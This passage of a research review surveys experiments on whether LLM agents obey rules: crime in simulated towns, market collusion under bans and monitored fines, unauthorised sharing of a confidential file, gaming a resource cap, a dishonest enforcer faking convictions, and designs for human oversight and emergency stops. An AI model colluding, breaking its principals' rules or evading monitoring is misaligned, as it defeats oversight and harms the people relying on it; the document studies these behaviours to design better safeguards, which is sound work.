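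Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on how those around it behave. One provoked agent is weak evidence for a general tendency, and three offences in 4,122 actions is a very low rate. But an operator who had tested a model only among copies of itself would have missed these offences.

Drift might also improve behaviour. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, a fall that Akkil and colleagues attribute to better-behaved neighbours restraining them. But the roles Grok filled could explain part of the fall. Grok agents had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and none played Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose profile recommends physical confrontation.

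Groups can also form norms that none of their members proposed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, in which groups of language-model agents settled on shared conventions, sometimes with a collective bias that no single agent had shown. Agents have little reason to break a convention that helps them coordinate, just as drivers have little reason to use the wrong side of the road. So such experiments show how a norm can arise, but they don't test whether agents will obey it when they could gain by breaking it.

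### The same town with penalties and blocked crimes

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what enforcement would change. The program behind Emergence World isn't public, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs. They kept the ten characters but used fewer tools and simulated only two or three days per run. They chose a newer Grok model for every agent because the original Grok town had been so violent. They ran 79 simulations in four studies, recording their hypotheses beforehand. The three researchers designed parts of the enforcement system they were testing, which gives them an interest in its success, but they published the data from every run.

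In the second study, agents could profit from crime, because punching or intimidating someone raised an agent's Influence, which now determined its wages. Some towns penalized a crime if someone reported it and the report was proven. Proof was either uncertain, with odds taken from Australian crime statistics, or certain, because the software kept a signed record of every action. In other towns, the software blocked crimes. The table shows totals across five runs of each arrangement.

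| What backed the bans | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Penalties, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Software that refuses crimes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with penalties than without them, because one character, Anchor, committed most of it. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than something to avoid. Among the other nine characters, crime was lower with penalties, and lowest when proof was certain.

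The other nine can't have learned this restraint mainly from being punished, since agents filed only 11 reports in the five runs with certain proof. The warning in their prompts is a likelier explanation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues told agents in one condition that a reported crime "may be proven" and in the other that it always would be. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

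Victims rarely reported crimes because they had to walk to the police station. When the third study let them report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. Anchor kept committing crimes even when proof was certain, but the other nine characters committed only 11, compared with 28 when proof was uncertain. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

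The penalties may simply have been too small. If victims report a share r of crimes, a report succeeds with probability q, the penalty is S and the crime gains G, then a self-interested agent loses by offending only when

r × q × S > G.

An agent gained 80 points of Influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Offenders therefore lose Influence on average only if more than 38% of crimes lead to a penalty. A third of crimes were reported, so offenders would still have gained Influence on average if every report had been proven. It isn't clear that the agents reasoned this way, though. When the researchers stopped Influence from affecting wages, crime fell in only three of six pairs of runs.

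Software that refused criminal actions prevented all crime in eight runs across the first two studies. The agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. In another run, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then turned to punching. Blocking works only for acts that a programmer can specify, so agents could still mislead or insult each other in permitted messages. The researchers didn't measure this. One town with no crime still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

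The last study tested a dishonest enforcer. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town. In five runs, that organisation let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and upheld 55 false reports against the other two organisations' agents. When every organisation checked the others' actions for itself, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions.

Tyler's research suggests that people cooperate less with authorities they consider unfair. The mistreated agents showed no sign of this. They attempted 5 crimes against the host organisation's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but none succeeded, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. Two simulated days may be too short for distrust to grow, and the agents' prompts still included assurances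 that the system worked.

### A written ban that failed, and one that worked

Penalties and blocks are unnecessary if agents will follow a written rule, but the results of two experiments from 2026 appear to conflict on whether they will. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents in a simulated market. Two firms make the same two products, and each has a cost advantage in one. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can keep prices high by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

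Some firms had no rule against this. Others had a written ban on coordinating, dividing the market and holding back output. In a third group, a program checked the market for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, fines and, as a last resort, suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Each arrangement was run 90 times, with three models used separately and in pairs.

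Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with monitored penalties. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. The ban's effect also depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

Abdullah X (August 2026) found in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* that a written rule worked almost perfectly. An agent held a confidential file and had to choose who should handle a task. Choosing a specialist at another organisation had the highest payoff, but the agent could send the file there only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive material. Four models each faced 96 versions of the task under each of six arrangements, for 384 episodes per arrangement.

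| Arrangement | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule, with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Software guard using the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Software guard using the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule specified that an outside specialist's greater skill didn't justify sending the file, and that ordinary editing didn't lift the restriction. It also gave the agent two alternatives, using an internal specialist or asking for approval. Agents committed no violations in 384 episodes, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a separate test that varied the task's wording, agents broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes.

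The detailed written rule and the guard that used the original permission both prevented every violation, but the written rule produced more obedience. Agents given that rule never attempted a violation, while the guard had to block attempts in 51 episodes. Blocked agents could try something else, and in 44 of those episodes they went on to finish the task properly. The other guard failed because it relied on a permission record that could change even when the real restriction had not.

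### Why the two results differ

In the delegation task, breaking the rule gained an agent at most one point. Sending the file without approval earned 10 points, while asking for approval first earned 9. In a quarter of the episodes, an internal route also earned 10, so breaking the rule gained nothing.

Collusion could be more rewarding. In the earlier version of the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to reproduce, the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Suppose a unit costs a firm 40 to make if it is good at making that product and 50 if it isn't. If both firms compete, each does best by making about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Prices are then about 63, and each firm earns

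46.7 × (63.3 − 40) + 26.7 × (63.3 − 50) = about 1,444.

If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each earns 60 × (70 − 40) = 1,800. Dividing the market raises profits by about 25%, compared with 11% for skipping approval in the delegation task.

The market ban was also less clear than the delegation rule. It combined an instruction not to specialise with an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise the firm's own profit, which the rest of the prompt had already set as the goal. Even honest competitors make more of the product that costs them less, as the 47 and 27 units above illustrate, and the ban didn't define how much specialisation was too much. An agent could easily believe it was obeying the ban, but it would know it was breaking the delegation rule.

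But adding a number to a rule doesn't always help. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system capped each request at 30. When agents could see the cap, some that needed less asked for exactly 30. Among agents trying to maximise the group's welfare, the number doing so rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding a short instruction to request only what they needed reduced that number to zero.

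Length of play may matter as well. The delegation task ended after at most six actions, and only one model made decisions. Firms in the market dealt with the same rival repeatedly, saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes on strategy, so they had time to discover an arrangement that no single decision would have produced. Dividing the market also makes sense only if the firms expect to benefit from it later, because in the example above, a firm that suddenly made 20 units of its rival's product would earn 200 more that round.

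The monitored penalties made collusion more expensive, but they also came with guidance. Each round, firms received a notice stating what the program was checking for, whether they were under review and how to recover, including the advice to "diversify across commodities". This guidance was clearer than the written ban. The researchers had also tried several versions of the penalty system and kept one that worked well, but they did not change the ban's wording. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the information.

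The fines were probably large enough to make collusion unprofitable, though. They ranged from 35% to 100% of a firm's profits in a round. On the figures above, collusion gains a firm 356 and the smallest fine is 630, so collusion stops being profitable if the program fines the firm in a little over half of rounds. At the highest rate, a fine in one round out of five is enough. The program checked every round automatically, whereas the town's penalties depended on reports from victims, who reported only a third of crimes.

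Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to optimise don't reliably obey written prohibitions. Abdullah X's results show that this is too broad, because a clear written rule can be enough when the agent gives up little by obeying and has an acceptable alternative. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish which feature matters most, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

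### Choosing an institution or a leader

Agents may also be able to choose whether to be subject to enforcement. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which agents playing a public goods game could join an institution that punished free-riders. Models that used extended reasoning often avoided the institution and free-rode, while some other models joined and cooperated.

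Those models are now old, and the contrast may no longer hold. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four games where private and common interests conflict. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all six consistently defected in games played only once, whether or not they used extended reasoning.

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms for encouraging cooperation. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, let a mediator act for them, or sign a contract about payments between them. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners changed.

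A contract can change which action benefits a player most. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A lone defector now ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, while two defectors give each other 2 points and still end with 1 each. Each player therefore gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

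A mediator can achieve the same thing. If both players hand over their decisions, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player, so neither can exploit the other for trusting the mediator. Most agents explained their choices at least partly by self-interest, so these mechanisms don't depend on respect for rules. They work by removing the gain from defecting, which means success under them isn't evidence of compliance in the strict sense.

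Agents with a leader are still tempted to take too much of a shared resource. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as a fishery. In each cycle, four candidates each proposed a policy, and the other agents elected one of them. The winner's policy guided the group, but every agent still chose its own catch in private. Only the leader saw what each agent had taken, and it could lie about this in a public report.

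In an experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, elected leadership raised a measure of the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. They also tested groups with a fixed leader and with none, so the experiment varied who set the policy, but the policy itself varied too. Candidates ranged from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose those who aimed to maximise the group's reward. A group with an elected leader could therefore do better because it had a better policy, even if its members didn't care who had written it.

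### Who wrote the rules in these experiments

| Experiment | Who made the rules tested | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | The designers; agents added laws, but nobody measured obedience to them | The model |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | The designers | How the town enforced its bans, and whether the enforcer was honest |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The researchers | No rule, a written ban or monitored penalties |
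| Abdullah X | The researcher | The wording of the rule and the type of guard |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The researchers set up the mechanisms, which players could choose to use | The mechanism, the game and the model |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Elected or fixed leaders, or nobody | Who led, and with it the policy |

None of these experiments gave agents the same rule from different makers and compared how well they obeyed it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models that all faced the same choice of institution. Rehm couldn't have made the comparison for catch limits, because the fishery's software enforced them. The penalties that voters adopted in Niranjani and colleagues' games often required actions that the games didn't offer.

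An Anthropic experiment described by Hyland-Wood and colleagues comes closer to testing obedience to a self-made rule. Agents in a conflict proposed a performance tournament to settle it and ran it themselves, and the losers stood down. The winner had chosen measures that favoured itself, which might have given the losers a reason to reject the result. It is unknown whether they would have stood down as readily if a human had imposed the same tournament.

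## Designing a test that separates who wrote a rule from what it says

To find out whether AI agents have a democracy premium, an experimenter has to give the same rule to several groups and vary only how it came to bind them. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) applied similar logic to markets, changing only the rules of exchange while four buyers and four sellers traded with fixed values, costs and payoffs. The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central rule matched their bids, and 56.4% when they bargained in pairs. The design proposed below varies the rule's origin instead, and it has not been tested.

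### Two rules, each with four origins

Six agents play the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, without the eliminations that gave Niranjani and colleagues' agents a reason to harm each other. One rule, which voting agents had written, sets a minimum contribution of 7 tokens. The other, which came from the search, requires agents to contribute all 10. Agents can follow either rule without an administrator, and no software enforces either one. Each rule has four possible origins, which makes eight conditions.

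| Origin | What happens before play | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | They vote for the rule | Their vote decided it |
| Overridden | They vote for the rule, but the vote doesn't count | The designer set it |
| Designer | They have no vote on the rule | The designer set it |
| Inherited | An earlier group voted for the rule | Earlier agents adopted it by vote |

An agent gains more by breaking the 10-token rule than the 7-token rule, so the useful comparisons are between different origins of the same rule. Comparing the adopted and overridden conditions measures the premium with the votes held fixed. Comparing the designer and overridden conditions shows whether ignoring a vote lowers compliance, which would inflate that premium. Comparing the adopted and inherited conditions shows whether the agents have to take part themselves.

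To remove selection effects, Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way. Software allows a stricter comparison because the experimenter can save a group's state just after it votes for a rule and continue the game from there twice, once with the vote counting and once with it overridden. Both branches start with the same agents, memories and votes. For the designer condition, the experimenter can return to the state before the ballot and have the agents vote on a name for their group instead.

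### What to record

The main measure is the share of agents that obey the rule in the first round after it takes effect, before they see what the others do. An agent does better by free-riding in that round, so obeying counts as compliance in the strict sense. Later rounds show whether any difference lasts.

Compliance must have room to rise. By the earlier estimate, Niranjani and colleagues' agents contributed 97% of their tokens under an imposed rule, so a vote could barely increase contributions. A pilot should therefore look for conditions in which roughly half the agents obey the designer's rule, perhaps by using another model or telling agents to maximise their own tokens.

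Three other measures would show what kind of compliance this is:

- Reports of violations. In some runs, a scripted player takes one seat and sometimes contributes nothing, after the instructions have warned that some players may follow scripts. Reporting it costs 1 token, so an agent that reports is paying to uphold the rule.
- Requests to amend. Agents can write to the designer, who will read the requests after the game. An agent that obeys a rule while asking for a change is behaving differently from one that quietly breaks it.
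- Compliance after incentives change. Halfway through, the multiplier falls to 0.75, so obeying now makes the group poorer. A premium at this point would be harmful, because voting would have made the agents cling to a bad rule. The best result would be more obedience at 1.5 and more requests to amend at 0.75.

With this many measures, the experimenter should name one main comparison beforehand, such as first-round compliance under adopted and overridden rules.

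### How many runs it takes

Suppose agents' true compliance rates match those of the fine's supporters at Brown (82% when chosen, 58% when imposed), and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, the number of independent agents needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

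With rates of 0.82 and 0.58, this is

(1.270 + 0.525)² / 0.24² = about 56.

But six agents in one run aren't independent, because they share a history and may share a model. If m agents share a run and their behaviour has a correlation of r, the required number of agents grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With six agents and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the experimenter needs 140 agents, or 24 runs, in each condition.

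A smaller premium takes many more. The overall premium at Brown was about 14 points, which would raise compliance from 58% to 72%.

| Compliance rates compared | Independent agents | Agents if correlation is 0.3 | Runs if correlation is 0.3 | Runs if all six always act alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% and 82% | 56 | 140 | 24 | 56 |
| 58% and 72% | 181 | 453 | 76 | 181 |

These numbers are per condition, so the eight conditions need 192 runs for the larger difference and 608 for the smaller. Kumar and colleagues spent $50 to $100 on a search of about 180 simulations. At that price, 608 runs would cost roughly $170 to $340, or more with more expensive models. Testing whether the premium differs between the two rules takes about twice as many runs per condition, for a difference of the same size.

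The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and a pilot should replace it with an estimate. Pairing the two branches of each saved game may reduce the number of runs needed, because the branches share everything up to the vote.

### When the label does the work

Agents might obey a rule more because the prompt contains authoritative words, whether or not they chose the rule. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions along with a note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model otherwise got right. A factual note in the same format, tested on the open models, overturned at most 2.9%.

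A wrong answer can sway a model even when the prompt names no source for it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, put a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Six models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they only received the question again. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the figure further, but minimal labels for ordinary people didn't reliably do so. A test of the premium therefore needs runs in which the rule has no stated origin, and others in which the label is an irrelevant fact of similar length, such as the date the rule took effect.

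A vote also tells agents that a majority wanted the rule, and models may respond to that alone. In *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), six older models often failed to put the developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones. Even the best model followed the developer's instruction alone in an average of just 45.8% of cases. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined one small model from the same set and found it sided much more consistently with whatever the prompt described as the majority's choice. Showing the tally in both the adopted and overridden branches controls for this, because both groups then know that most members supported the rule.

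The word "designer" may be an even stronger cue. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) states in its full title that human experts matter more to language models than other models do. Developers also train agents to follow instructions from the people who deploy them. Agents could therefore obey an imposed rule more than one they chose, which would be a negative premium.

Agents might instead ignore a rule's origin altogether. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed agents in discussions of a policy that most of them had instructions to oppose privately. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents avoided criticising it in public. Whether the policy came from a weak peer signal or a top-down mandate made no significant difference. This is compatible with the findings of Kumar and Chopra, whose models had a factual question to answer and could take a verified source as evidence.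 The opponents in YS's study also had instructions to fit in, and the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, so authority had little room to raise the rate.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) give a stronger reason to expect indifference in *Blind Refusal*. They asked models for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, imposed without authority, or subject to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often while discussing what was wrong with the rule. Helping a user break a rule isn't the same as breaking one's own, but a model with this habit might obey rules equally, whoever wrote them. The test could check for this by adding a label that attributes the rule to a player in another game who has no authority over the group. If agents obey that rule as faithfully as their own, the lack of a premium for self-chosen rules reflects indiscriminate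 obedience.

Each label also needs several wordings. A short note dramatically changed how Rehm's agents voted, so a premium that appears under only one wording is weak evidence about the effect of voting.

### Identical voters and famous experiments

Copies of one model may all vote alike, so the experimenter should report how often votes split and include groups that mix models. The experimenter should also describe the other voters' identity the same way in every condition, since *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity depends on that description.

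Running one model many times gives a precise estimate for that model only. In Chupilkin's markets, Gemini achieved 100% of the possible gains with central matching and 35.2% in a continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet achieved 63.8% and 81.4%. The premium could vary as much between models, so the test needs to include several models and report results for each separately.

Models' training data also includes descriptions of the experiments that researchers adapt for them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Asch's conformity test, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines before the subject replies. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Niranjani and colleagues used, never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary task. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer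 before giving the group's wrong one. With invented symbols in place of the lines, the rate was 39.2%. Two Llama models' conformity rates stayed near zero throughout.

An agent that recognised a test of democratic rules could reproduce the published human result. The experimenter can check for this by moving the game to an unfamiliar setting, such as pumps sharing a cooling system, and by naming the hypothesis in some groups' prompts. If the premium for democratically chosen rules is large only when the prompt names the hypothesis, the agents are probably acting out what they have read. The same premium in plain and unfamiliar settings would be better evidence of a real effect, though agents could still recognise the test without mentioning it.

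### Whether the agent remembers voting

An agent may have lost the record of its vote by the time it has to follow the rule. Two experiments suggest that the form of this record matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a model answered questions about the latitude of cities, then decided again after receiving advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, seeing it made almost no difference (33.2% against 31.3%).

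Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to judge the risk and correctness of computer code and other actions. Models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation, particularly if they had really produced it. Only telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. Neither experiment measured obedience, but together they suggest that telling a model it voted for a rule could influence it less than having its actual vote in the conversation.

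The adopted condition should therefore come in three versions. In the first, the agent's ballot and reasons remain in its transcript. In the second, the experimenter deletes them but truthfully tells the agent that it voted for the rule. In the third, the agent receives only the rule. Comparing the three would show whether any advantage of adopted rules depends on the original record, on being told about the vote, or on neither.

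The wording of the ballot matters too. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position. The gap between the two groups was 4.2 standard deviations when the prompt offered a free choice of essay and 3.2 when it assigned one. The choice was largely an illusion, since the prompt also indicated which essay would be more useful. Lehr and colleagues see a parallel with the human need for consistency, but the words "freely choose" could have produced the larger gap on their own. In the proposed test, the adopted and overridden branches have identical ballots, so this wording can't explain a difference between them.

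### Avoiding false labels

Falsely telling half the groups that they had chosen the rule would be simpler than holding votes, and experiments on models often use such fictions. The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, for example, didn't exist. But an agent with a complete transcript could notice that no vote took place, and a weak effect might then reflect disbelief. Accounts of the experiment could also enter the training data of later models and make them doubt true labels. If agents have interests, which is disputed, deceiving them is also a moral problem.

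With saved states, the experimenter doesn't need to tell these lies. Each group really votes, and the experimenter truthfully tells each branch whether the vote counted. Deleting a ballot withholds information, but the experimenter can tell agents at the start that parts of their history may be missing.

### What a vote leaves behind

A person who votes for a rule remembers doing so and may feel bound by it months later, even if nobody mentions the vote. Voting doesn't change the weights of an ordinary language-model agent, so the only trace of the vote is text in the agent's context or stored notes. Without that text, the agent is identical to a copy that never voted.

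The inherited condition can test this directly by giving a new copy of the same model the complete transcript of an agent that voted, including its ballot. The copy is then in almost the same position as the original agent, which also relies on the transcript to know what it has done. Which of them "really" voted may have no effect on their behaviour beyond what the transcript records. If the full transcript produces a premium but a one-line statement about earlier voters doesn't, the premium depends on the record, and taking part matters only because it creates that record.

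An operator could still use such a premium to reduce violations. But a forged transcript might work equally well, so the result wouldn't show that the agents had consented to anything. The premium could also be fragile, so the experimenter can measure compliance again after the software replaces the old messages with a summary, after another agent claims the vote was unfair, and in a new session that starts with only the agent's notes. A premium that survived all three would be more like a human commitment than one that disappeared when the ballot was no longer in the context. Developers could also train a model on records of its own votes, which would leave a trace in the weights, and then test whether it obeys those rules with no reminder in its prompt.

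## Keeping humans in charge of rules that agents write or that a search finds

Voting may make agents more obedient, but that is useful only if people can control the rules. To do so, people need to be able to read the rules, predict their effects, change or cancel them, and say who is responsible for the results. Neither having agents write the rules nor finding them by search is better on all four counts.

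### Reading the rules and foreseeing their effects

Optimised rules are usually easier to read. Niranjani and colleagues say the guidance in voted rules is five to ten times longer than in optimised rules, but the examples they print differ by less. In the public goods game, the search's three rules contain about 60 words of guidance, and the best voting group's three contain about 180. In the gridworld, where each set has seven rules, the totals are roughly 290 and 470.

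The voted rules are harder to follow than their length suggests because they have been amended repeatedly. For example, the text of one gridworld rule includes the fact that a penalty fell from 10% of an agent's share to 5%, and the rule's one-line summary describes this change instead of what the rule requires.

The rules also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent that makes one contribution every five turns, half of what the group requires, loses 5% of its resource share in the next cycle. After a second failure in a row, another rule grants it a one-time increase of 7%, and a further rule sets aside 12% of the communal resources for agents that fell short. Someone who approved these rules one at a time might find each reasonable, but together they reward an agent for failing twice. The mistake had no effect in the gridworld, which had no resource shares, but it would in an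 environment that enforced the rules.

Short rules can be faulty too. The search's punishment rule requires punishing both players if two free-ride, but nobody can do that within the rule's limit of one token per round. Hardly anyone free-rode, so the tests gave the search little basis for correcting this fault.

An operator can test optimised rules in simulation before using them, but the test covers only the conditions and outcomes that somebody included. An untested condition, such as a lower multiplier, is easy to identify, but a poor objective is harder to spot because you can't tell from the rules what the search was maximising. The operator should therefore publish the scoring formula with the rules.

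When agents vote on laws, an overseer can see who proposed a law, who opposed it and what reasons they gave. Those reasons may be incomplete. Rehm's agents voted differently when the ballot showed a law's code instead of a summary, and an agent's explanation of its vote might not mention the effect of the ballot's format.

### Changing a rule and answering for it

An optimised rule stays the same until an operator replaces it, so people know which text is in force and can restore an earlier one, but somebody has to notice when conditions have changed. Agents that make their own rules may notice sooner, but they may also change the rules within hours of a person reading them. An overseer needs a dated record of every version, kept where the agents can't alter it.

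Cancelling a rule doesn't undo the effects it has already had. If a person strikes down an expulsion law two rounds after the vote, it may be too late to help the expelled agent. A delay between the vote and enforcement would give people time to step in, but it would also slow down urgent measures.

It is easier to tell who is responsible for a rule that a search finds, because particular people chose the score, ran the search and installed the result. When agents working for five principals adopt a harmful rule by three votes to two, responsibility could fall on the principal whose agent proposed it, the principals whose agents voted for it, or the operator that let the agents make rules. The principals can settle this beforehand, for instance by agreeing that the operator compensates outsiders and then recovers the money from the principals.

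### Approval, fixed cores and expiry dates

Human approval of every amendment gives people the most direct control, but only if they see more than the agents did. Rehm's agents approved a law after seeing a trial run, and it unexpectedly expelled four of them. A person who saw only that trial run would probably have approved the law too. A useful review would test each law in several imagined situations, such as a nearly empty lake or a member with no savings.

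Reviewing every change also takes a lot of time. If 10,000 agents in groups of five enacted laws at the rate of Rehm's groups with extended reasoning, they would enact about 21,000 in a single game. Spending five minutes on each would take about 1,770 hours. Reviewers with that many laws to read are likely to start approving them unread. Requiring approval for every change therefore suits small groups and rules that seldom change, including optimised rules, since each search produces only one text to review.

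Another option is to let agents change most rules but not a fixed core. The coding agent described in *Ouroboros* (2026) may rewrite its own code and prompts, but it can't delete five core principles. Its operators keep the power to shut it down, restore an earlier version or replace it. Under its constitution, no code, prompt or constitutional argument may delay an emergency stop. That provision is reliable only if the stop command runs outside anything the agent can edit, because otherwise it depends on the agent following it.

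In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ali Ghoroghi adapts Buchanan and Tullock's comparison of costs to decide which rules belong in the core. A rule belongs there if the worst harm from letting the present parties amend it exceeds the worst harm from being stuck with it. Ghoroghi is thinking mainly of harm to people absent from the decision, such as future tenants, but the public goods game illustrates how the comparison works.

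Suppose the designers must decide whether to protect the rule to contribute 10 tokens. If agents repeal it at a multiplier of 1.5 and all stop contributing, each earns 10 tokens instead of 15, a loss of 5. If they can't repeal it and the multiplier falls to 0.75, each earns 7.5 instead of 10, a loss of 2.5. On these figures, the rule belongs in the core. But at any multiplier m below 1, being stuck with the rule costs each player

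10 − 10m

tokens, which is more than 5 once m is below 0.5. Designers who think the multiplier could fall that far should leave the rule open to amendment. The comparison shows them what they disagree about, but they still have to decide which futures to take seriously.

A search can also keep a fixed core of rules if the operator discards any candidate that breaks one of them, however well it scores. Subtracting points for a breach would be a weaker protection, because a large enough gain in productivity could outweigh the penalty.

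Designers can also limit what agents may make rules about. Ghoroghi imagines an office building on a hot afternoon, when the electricity grid's agent asks for less cooling. The tenants' agent may raise the usual temperature limit by one degree, to 27, as long as it logs its consent. No agent may waive a 28-degree ceiling that protects the occupants. Changing the ceiling would require notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's sign-off.

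The building operator's agent then submits a plan that would probably bring the top floor to 27.5 degrees. The checking software allows for an error of 1.2 degrees, so it calculates a worst case of 28.7 and rejects the plan. Within half a minute, the agent submits a milder plan with a worst case of 27.9, and the software accepts it. Nobody has to approve either plan, because people set the limits in advance.

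An agent's principal can appeal against a refusal to human auditors. Thermometers will show when the software has wrongly allowed a plan, but nobody learns how warm the building would have become under a plan it wrongly refused, so excessive caution could go unnoticed for a long time. Ghoroghi suggests replaying refused plans on a more detailed model. The approach works best for limits that sensors can measure, and a ban on treating some tenants unfairly would be much harder to check.

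Finally, rules can expire unless someone renews them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) mentions decisions that bind for two years or until a model passes a particular test. Expiry would be especially useful for laws that agents approve readily because the harm seems remote, as with the deferred removals in the fishery. If an emergency power lapsed after three rounds, the agents would have to vote for it again. But a catch limit could lapse too, and the agents might empty the lake before they renewed it. It therefore makes sense for new powers to expire by default while protective limits stay in force. An expiry date on optimised rules could require the operator to retest them under current conditions.

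### Software that enforces, and people who judge

The fines in the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues came from Institutional AI, a broader framework that the same team describes in a companion paper led by Pierucci. The rules are in a public document, the manifest, which is separate from the agents. One program checks for breaches, another applies penalties, and a log records every decision. Each agent has a status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the manifest lists everything that can change that status. Regulators can inspect all this without access to the models.

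The manifest follows a grammar for rules by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A complete rule specifies who it covers, what they must or may do, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't comply. "Each player must contribute 10 tokens every round" lacks the last part, so Crawford and Ostrom would call it a norm. Adding a fine for not contributing makes it a rule. Writing rules in this form would help a reader notice a missing penalty, but it wouldn't show whether anyone is there to enforce one.

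The companion paper argues that overseeing rules takes less work than overseeing agents. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, and a group of N agents contains

N(N − 1) / 2

pairs to check. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and nearly 50 million for 10,000. The rules need checking only once, and the work of monitoring grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

This comparison is too favourable to the rules. To know whether a fine is large enough, an overseer has to know how much agents could gain by working together and how often the monitor would catch them, and both may change as the group grows. The paper's argument about simplicity is more convincing. A system with two statuses has about three settings to check, while one with four has at least 18. But under the simpler system, a minor pricing anomaly and a deliberate cartel lead to the same suspension.

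*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) combines many of these arrangements in a proposal for agents with different owners. Agents write the rules, software carries them out and humans adjudicate. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run when their conditions are met.

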